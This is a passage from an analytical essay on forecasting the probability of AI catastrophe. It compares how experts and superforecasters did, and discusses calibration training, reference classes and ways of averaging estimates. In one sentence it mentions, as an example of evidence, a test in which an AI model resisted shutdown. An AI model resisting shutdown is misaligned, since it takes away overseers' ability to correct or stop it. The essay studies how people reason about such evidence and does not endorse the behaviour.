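|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the average likelihood ratio for one result is about 3. The fair ratio is somewhere between 3 and 65, which is a good but not overwhelming reason to trust the experts more than the superforecasters on near-term AI progress.

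The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' 0.60 million, so the experts were about 60 times too high. The price of green hydrogen was $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

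Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The sceptics' starting assumption that the world usually changes slowly did well on such questions and badly on AI, and we can learn little from its overall score about which kind of question an AI catastrophe resembles.

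Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. Taking the participants' median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Markets also pool many people's judgements, and *The knowability of the future* reports that across about a million resolved contracts in 12 subject areas, events happened about as often as market prices implied. But those contracts ran from hours to years and had clear outcomes, so we can't assume that a forecast for 2100 would be as well calibrated.

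People also underestimated AI outside the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a project by Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both forecast scores that were too low, and results on tests such as MATH were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible.

### People who expected rapid progress

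A later survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, collected predictions about 2025 from 421 people, most of whom found it through a newsletter or social media. Most were already worried about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Participants could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

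| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
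| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Overall, about 77% of the ranges contained the actual outcome, which is close to the 80% that people intended and much better than the software professionals did. One row may be slightly out of date, because Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis. A more important limitation is that everyone answered the same seven questions, so the 906 ranges are much weaker evidence of good calibration than 906 independent ranges would be. If one or two outcomes had been different, hundreds of ranges would have changed from right to wrong. Fewer than half of the participants gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful forecasters.

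The median forecasts for the five AI tests were mostly good, and far better than the tournament's forecasts of AI. That may have been because these people understood AI better, but they were also forecasting only a year ahead and could see how fast language models had improved since 2022. Some answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%.

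The forecasters were worse at predicting how AI would affect the world. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned and about three times as much public concern as there was. They also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Three of these questions had clear answers, all "yes", and the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, but forecasts of AI's effects matter because an AI catastrophe depends on what people and institutions do with AI as well as on what it can do in a test.

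### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also underestimated AI progress, although few of its questions have resolved. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

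A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means solving five. When the institute asked the question, the best models had each solved only one problem, but between them they had solved three. The experts were still off by about five years on this question, but a test with so few problems can make progress look more sudden than it was.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's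 Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median. Since the record can only rise, the experts' and superforecasters' medians will probably be too low as well.

Superforecasters no longer seem more sceptical than experts about this kind of progress. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour tasks with the same reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Since the summer of 2025, both groups had also raised their forecasts of AI's overall impact by 2040, and among people who answered both times, superforecasters had raised theirs about twice as much. They may have had more to learn because they had made larger errors on AI in 2022. This change would be hard to explain if their doubts about AI came only from a stable temperament.

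Choosing the best forecasters would remove only some of the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if everyone agreed to trust a single expert, that expert would typically still think a wide range of outcomes possible.

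Some of the panel's questions will also be hard to score as forecasts of AI. One asks whether most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so to answer it well, members must predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Such questions are easy to misread, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers pointed out that it had misreported one.

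### Whether accurate forecasters worry more

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in its 2022 tournament on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several long-term risks, and found that every correlation was close to zero. If the people who predict AI best had also given the highest probabilities of catastrophe, that would have been some reason to take those probabilities more seriously.

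Accuracy and worry could still be related. With at most 169 people, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.15 in either direction. Many of the 38 questions were about energy or weapons, so they may have measured general forecasting skill more than understanding of AI.

In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the five AI tests than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI grouped people by timelines rather than P(doom), and nearly everyone in the survey expected AI to advance quickly by most people's standards.

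Someone worried about AI risk could reply that the comparison between groups matters more. In 2022, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters both to the AI progress that followed and to extinction from AI. But these are just two groups, which differ in many other ways, and a group that predicts the speed of AI progress well could still misjudge the danger.

Suppose a forecaster accepts the expert panel's median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. She starts with a 25% chance of rapid progress, so her overall estimate is 4%. After seeing how badly people underestimated AI, she raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%. Her estimate of catastrophe rises to only 6.8%, so most of her disagreement with someone at 20% or more is about something other than the speed of progress.

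The next large batch of the tournament's questions is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from those who don't.

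## Methods for correcting these influences

Psychologists have tested several ways to make people's probabilities more accurate, mostly on questions that would be resolved within months. A method that works by letting people learn from their results won't do much for a P(doom) forecast about 2100, but one that changes how people look for reasons or weigh evidence might help.

### Calibration training

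In the simplest kind of calibration training, people answer many questions, say how sure they are of each answer, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. In experiments published in 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people up to 11 sessions of 200 questions each. Most of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and only some of it carried over to other kinds of task.

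The largest test came from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years and 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from a reference class, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams.

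The table shows Brier scores from the second year. The tournament used an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
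| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Forty-five minutes of training cut the errors of people working alone by about 8% to 9%. Working in a team helped more. The superforecasters did far better than anyone else, but the researchers had picked them for their accuracy, so their scores don't show what an ordinary person could gain from joining an elite team. The superforecasters also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams.

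In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) followed the project for four years and found that training improved accuracy by roughly 6% to 11%. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were the most accurate, while the lessons on political science made no apparent difference. But forecasters chose when to use each lesson, and they may have used comparison classes mostly on questions where a good one was easy to find.

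Much of the forecasters' accuracy came from keeping up with events. Mellers and colleagues' questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of that period, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth. Someone forecasting for 2100 is still at an early stage of the question, and will be for decades.

Even a good method can fail on a single question. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at the base rate of about 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. Then, on December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working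 alone. Such accidents mostly even out over 199 questions, but a P(doom) is a forecast on a single question.

A forecaster could still use practice questions to measure her overconfidence and correct her P(doom) for it. If only 85% of the claims she gives a 95% probability come true, multiplying all her log-odds by about 0.59 would fix this. The correction would raise a P(doom) of 0.12% to 1.9%, and one of 20% to 31%. Both rise because the correction assumes that overconfident people stray too far from 50%. A sceptic could reasonably say that she should move towards a low base rate instead, but that would reopen the question of which base rate applies.

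### Considering the opposite

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that people became better calibrated when they wrote down reasons why their chosen answer might be wrong. Writing down reasons why it might be right didn't help, presumably because people had already thought of those.

A 1984 study by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston is closer to the AI debate because its participants had strong opinions. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. People usually find fault with studies that contradict their views, and telling the participants to be fair and unbiased made little difference. The bias mostly disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

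People can check how they judge evidence about AI by asking whether they would have judged it the same way if it had pointed to the opposite conclusion. For example, someone who dismisses as artificial a test in which a model resisted shutdown can ask whether they would also have dismissed an equally artificial test in which the model obeyed. If they would have accepted it, they are applying a double standard, however large the risk turns out to be.

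The exercise can backfire when people try to think of too many alternatives. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people could easily think of two ways an event might have turned out differently but struggled to think of ten, and that those who struggled became more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable. A sceptic who tries to list ten routes to extinction and gets stuck after four may likewise become more sceptical.

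Considering the opposite also seems better suited to judging new evidence than to changing a prior belief. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person study could list the other side's best arguments fairly accurately, but their estimates hardly changed.

### Naming the source of a mood

In a study Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983, an interviewer phoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. On a ten-point scale, people rated their satisfaction about two points lower on rainy days. But when the interviewer began by asking about the weather, the difference almost disappeared. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their mood as information until something reminds them that it has an irrelevant cause.

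To apply this to AI risk, a forecaster would stop before writing down a number, ask how she feels and why, and set aside any feeling that has nothing to do with AI. This takes little effort, but the evidence for it is weak. The original 1983 study used tiny groups. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless later looked at more than a million Americans and found hardly any link between the weather and life satisfaction. In nine experiments, Stevie Yap and colleagues found that mood had much less effect on such judgements than the 1983 study suggested, so there may be little to correct.

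The method may also fail the people who need it most, those with an anxious temperament. Gasper and Clore reported in 1998 that pointing out an irrelevant cause of people's anxiety made those who weren't generally anxious rely less on that feeling when they estimated risks. Generally anxious people went on treating it as information.

A forecaster will probably get a more reliable estimate by answering on several different days, without looking at her earlier answers, and taking the median. If no new evidence has come in, any difference between her answers is error. She can measure that error without knowing the outcome, but the median won't remove a bias that affects her answer every day.

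### Reporting the prior separately

A forecaster can also publish her prior and her likelihood ratios instead of a single probability. Suppose a concerned forecaster starts at 1% and gives the evidence a combined likelihood ratio of 25, while a sceptic starts at 0.04% and gives it a ratio of 3. Their final estimates are about 20% and 0.12%, the final medians in the 22-person study. Readers can then see that their priors differ by a factor of about 25 and their readings of the evidence by a factor of about 8, so the two should probably spend more of their time discussing the priors.

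A reader who trusts the concerned forecaster's judgement of the evidence can also combine it with their own starting probability. A starting probability of 0.1%, for example, gives an estimate of 2.4%.

No experiment seems to have tested whether stating a prior and updating it with likelihood ratios makes people's estimates of AI risk more accurate. The method is also easy to misuse. Someone who has read about AI for ten years can't really remember what they thought before, and may choose whatever prior leads to the answer they already believe. They may also multiply likelihood ratios that aren't independent. If three papers describe versions of one finding with a likelihood ratio of 3, counting each paper separately gives a combined ratio of 27 instead of 3. And since the public's answers about extinction changed enormously when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of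 percentages, it would be sensible to state the prior in both forms.

### Reference-class forecasting

Daniel Kahneman worked with a small team on a new school curriculum in Israel, a project that took eight years. When he asked each member how long they would need to finish a proposal, the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the most experienced member what had happened to similar teams. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. He had known this when he gave his own estimate, but hadn't thought to use it.

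In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster picks a set of similar past cases, looks up how they turned out, and starts from that record before considering what is special about the new case. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues used this method for British transport planners in 2004. They calculated from past rail projects that a planner willing to accept a 50% chance of going over budget should add 40% to the first cost estimate, and one willing to accept only a 20% chance should add 57%.

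Comparison classes work well for railways because there are many of them, they are fairly similar, and nobody disputes their costs. In Chang and colleagues' study, comparison classes also seemed to help with political questions that looked unique, but the forecasters could find out within months whether they had chosen a good class.

### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong designed a method for cases with few close precedents. They suspected that people tend to look for an analogy that supports what they already expect and stop once they find one. For example, when American officials approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, they relied only on the record of Milford Haven in Wales. Critics warned that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker Sea Empress ran aground near there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

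The method has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and lists its possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, ideally at least five, who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as they can, without worrying yet about how close they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates how similar each case is from 0 to 10, and says which possible outcome it points to.
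5. The administrator uses a fixed rule to turn the ratings into a forecast, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case.

In the structured analogies method, experts never make the final forecast, so they have less opportunity to bias it towards what they already believed. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested the method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, and structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% when the expert had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

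The working paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), reports that guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time, so unaided experts were barely better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were most accurate on a dispute over water between two countries (92%, compared with 50% for unaided experts). They were less accurate than unaided judgement on a nurses' pay dispute (57%, compared with 73%), and on a telecoms takeover they were right only 8% of the time, well below chance.

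The overall advantage is uncertain because the study covered only eight conflicts. Green and Armstrong report a p-value of 0.04 from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. They also didn't assign experts to the two methods at random. Structured analogies took more work, so the people who completed the task may have been more knowledgeable or more motivated. The 60% figure may also reflect who the experts were, because an expert with experience of a similar dispute might have done well with any method.

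Later studies also found structured analogies more accurate than unaided judgement, though not always by much. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) found that the method improved accuracy by 8.4% on average when people forecast the impact of unusual events. *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (2019) tested a simpler version on 55 people with some expertise. This version also beat unaided judgement, and its advantage grew when people pooled their analogies in groups. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration, but they let participants decide how to collaborate.

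These results don't carry over easily to AI catastrophe. The experts in the conflict study chose from three to six outcomes of a familiar kind and did best when they had experienced something similar, but nobody has experienced the arrival of a more capable species. Experts' confidence may not help identify the best forecasts either. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes research by the same pair in which experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence ones 41%. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 103 forecasts, but it gives no reason to trust the more confident experts.

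### Choosing the classes brings the bias back

A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes can use several and give each a weight. Earlier, Laplace's rule gave a 1.9% chance of extinction when applied to past technologies and 83% when applied to other human species, and a calculation based on nuclear reactors gave 0.22%. The table combines these three estimates.

| Weight on technologies | Weight on human species | Weight on reactors | Combined estimate |
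|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 5.7% |
| 65% | 20% | 15% | 18% |

Nearly all the difference comes from the weight on other human species. Each extra percentage point of that weight adds about 0.8 points to the answer. Nobody can look the weight up, so the forecaster has to judge how much AI resembles a rival species. She and her opponents already disagreed about that, and an anxious person may well choose a higher weight than a calm one. The method doesn't remove the bias, but it is useful because it lets others see it.

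Reference classes can also stop applying when conditions change. Historically, about 29% of yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus had resolved "yes", so 29% was a reasonable starting point for a question someone knew nothing about. Between March and early July 2020, during the first months of the pandemic, about 54% resolved "yes". A base rate from ordinary times may be least reliable in the kind of period that people worried about AI expect.

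To make it harder to pick reference classes that suit a conclusion, forecasters could agree on the classes and their weights before anyone works out the base rates. Sceptics and people concerned about AI risk could also each nominate half the classes, with equal weights. That might produce a fairer starting point, but if both sides nominate the classes they already believed in, the result is an average of their opinions.

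### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

Averaging opinions often helps because people's errors partly cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But probabilities can be averaged in several ways, and the choice matters a great deal for P(doom).

The two groups in the 22-person study ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of those is:

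$$\frac{0.20 + 0.0012}{2} \approx 10\%$$

The geometric mean of their odds is:

$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.0012} \approx 0.0173$$

After eight weeks of argument, the geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a probability of 1.7%, about 6.5 times lower in odds than the arithmetic mean. The medians at the start of the study were 25% and 0.10%, which give an arithmetic mean of 12.6% and a geometric mean of 1.8%. The eight weeks therefore changed either average much less than switching from one to the other would have.

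The best way to average the two groups' estimates depends on why they disagree. If we think one group is right and the other wrong, but have no idea which, we should take the arithmetic mean, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%. If both groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by some factor, the geometric mean makes more sense.

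The geometric mean also stays consistent with Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. Suppose both groups accept a likelihood ratio of 3. The geometric mean is 4.9% whether we update each group's estimate before averaging or average first and then update. The arithmetic mean is 22% if we update first and 25% if we average first.

But one very low estimate can greatly reduce the geometric mean. The lowest final estimate among the study's sceptics was 0.0001%. The geometric mean of that and 20% is about 0.05%, and a single estimate of zero would make the mean zero. The arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, because it barely changes when a low estimate becomes far lower. It is about 10% whether the sceptic's estimate is 0.12% or 0.0001%, even though the first is more than a thousand times the second.

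The result also depends on how many people from each side are in the room.

| Rule | Equal weights | Three quarters to the concerned group | Three quarters to the sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 15% | 5.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 6.2% | 0.45% |

The Good Judgment Project had thousands of resolved forecasts to use in choosing a rule for combining them. Mellers and colleagues report that its best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight, discounted old forecasts, and then "extremized" the result by moving it further from 50%. Extremizing makes sense when people know different things, because someone with all their information would be more confident than any of them. After eight weeks of shared reading, the people in the AI study knew many of the same things. If we extremized their pooled estimate anyway by doubling its log-odds, it would drop from 1.7%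 to 0.03%. Without resolved forecasts about catastrophes, nobody can show whether 0.03% is better or worse than 10%, so anyone who publishes a pooled P(doom) should say which rule they used and what the other rule would have given.

### Cruxes due within a few years

Discussion can improve judgements more than averaging them does, if people have something to learn from each other. In the Good Judgment Project's first year, forecasters who could see the spread of other people's estimates were more accurate than those who worked alone, and those who could also discuss their reasons were more accurate still. But they were usually discussing events due within months, so news often settled their disagreements.

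Short-run cruxes are meant to give the AI debate the same advantage. By saying in advance how each answer would change their estimate, people commit to a likelihood ratio, so they can't easily explain the result away. They are the only method here that brings in new evidence about AI, but the evidence may be weak. The Forecasting Research Institute expected one of its best cruxes to close the gap between the groups by only about 5%.

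Several cruxes together might shift an estimate more than one would. Suppose a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% says that each of three surprising events would multiply the odds by 10. If the events are independent, seeing all three would raise the estimate to 55%. If they share a cause, such as a sudden improvement in AI agents, the second and third may add almost nothing, and the estimate should rise only to about 1.2%. The institute has also suggested looking for "red and green flags", unlikely events that would greatly change one side's mind. These flags might be more useful than cruxes that score well on average, because a sceptic's most informative evidence is by definition something they don't expect.

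### A forecast with bias factors

If temperament or community affects people's estimates, they could try to correct for this directly. An anxious person might halve their P(doom), or someone whose friends all work in AI safety might divide theirs by three. Liam Robins, a blogger who posts on an effective altruism forum, published an unusually detailed attempt at such an adjustment.

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, worked through 11 claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom, a list he took from the podcast host Liron Shapira. He gave most of the claims a probability and combined them. After some revisions, this "inside view" came to about 37.5%. That seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied it by three factors:

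- 0.75, because past predictions of doom have all failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters think the risk is tiny
- 0.6, because AI developers and government officials didn't seem to be panicking

The factors multiply to 0.09, which reduced Robins's estimate to 3.38%. He called them Bayes factors, another name for likelihood ratios, but those apply to odds and he applied them to a probability. Multiplying his initial odds of 0.6 by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%.

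The larger problem is double counting. Superforecasters know that past predictions of doom have failed, which is probably one reason their estimates are so low. They can also see how AI developers behave. If their estimates already account for both, Robins should have used only the factor of 0.2, which would have given him 10.7%. His probabilities for the 11 claims may also have included some of the same doubts.

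The factors also left room for his earlier opinion to influence the result. Before he began, Robins thought his P(doom) was between 1% and 5%, and his first published answer, 2.76%, fell in the middle of that range. He told readers that this was a warning sign of confirmation bias. One reader replied that the three factors had largely determined the result, and that Robins might have chosen different ones if the first part of his analysis had produced a different answer.

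During a debate on Shapira's podcast that summer, Robins raised his estimate from 3% to 8%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a year after the original post, Robins (2026) called his bias factors a mistake. His inside view had risen only slightly, to 42.22%, which the old factors would have reduced to 3.8%. He now ignored the developers and officials, partly because many of them had since started to warn about the risk. He also decided failed prophecies were the wrong reference class, since most came from people with little scientific knowledge. He preferred the class of leading experts who warn that their own field could cause extinction, and could think of only one other case, nuclear weapons.

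He kept the superforecasters but changed how he used them. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. He gave that a weight of 60% and his own figure a weight of 40%, and took the arithmetic mean:

$$0.6 \times 0.88\% + 0.4 \times 42.22\% \approx 17.42\%$$

With the same weights, the geometric mean of the odds would have given 4.9%. Robins acknowledges that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. The two figures may also describe different events, since the superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity. A participant in the 22-person study had raised a similar problem under the 2025 post, saying they put P(doom) at 20% to 30% but literal extinction below 5%.

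In log-odds, only about a ninth of the rise in Robins's estimate from 3.38% to 17.42% came from his inside view. The rest came from changing how he corrected it. Anyone can check this because Robins was more open about his reasoning than most people who publish a P(doom). Many others probably make similar adjustments in their heads.

### How large a correction for temperament should be

Robins adjusted for other people's opinions and for history. Adjusting for one's own personality would be harder, because nobody has measured how much it biases estimates of AI risk. Going by the rough figures in the section on traits, if the correlation between neuroticism and these estimates is 0.2, someone one standard deviation more neurotic than average would put the odds of catastrophe about 1.7 times as high as the average person does. Dividing that person's odds by 1.7 would lower an estimate of 20%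 to 13%. If the correlation is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 10%, and if it is zero, no correction is needed. The correlations in that section came from surveys of attitudes, so the correlation for probability estimates could be any of these.

Even a precise correlation between anxiety and risk estimates would only show how far anxious people's estimates are from the average person's, and the average person could be wrong too. If most people are too calm about AI, an anxious forecaster who corrects towards the average makes her estimate worse. To know which temperament leads to the most accurate estimates, researchers would have to compare forecasts with outcomes. They could do this for smaller harms, by checking whether neurotic forecasters overestimate how many AI incidents will happen in the next year, but any bias they found might be larger or smaller for a question about extinction.

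A forecaster can also correct for the same influence more than once. If she knows she is anxious, she may already have rounded her estimate down. If she then averages it with the estimates of calmer people and divides by 1.7, she has corrected for her anxiety three times.

The same applies to correcting for a community's influence. Someone whose colleagues all worry about AI has good reason to give their agreement less weight than the same number of independent opinions. But if she has already judged the arguments for herself and given her colleagues' agreement no weight, she has nothing to discount. It would help more to look for evidence her colleagues rarely discuss, or to ask someone outside the group to estimate the risk from the same facts.

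### Why the origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false

People sometimes use psychology to dismiss a view altogether, saying that someone believes in AI doom only because they are anxious, or doubts it only because they work for an AI company. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. An anxious engineer may inspect a bridge more often than her colleagues and find a crack they missed, and the crack is real even though anxiety led her to look for it.

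How someone came to hold a belief affects how much other people can learn from the fact that they hold it. Suppose anxious commentators warn of disaster 90% of the time when a technology is dangerous and 80% of the time when it isn't. Their warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, so it should raise a listener's estimate from 5% to 5.6%. A listener who raised their estimate to 20% because of the warning, and then learns how anxious the speaker is, should return to about 5% but go no lower, because an uninformative warning isn't evidence of safety. Similarly, reassurance from someone who is calm about everything should hardly lower anyone's estimate.

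If the speaker also gives reasons, listeners can check them without knowing anything about the speaker's personality. One of Robins's reasons for giving superforecasters less weight in 2026 was that they had badly underestimated AI's progress in competition mathematics, which is true whether he is anxious or calm.
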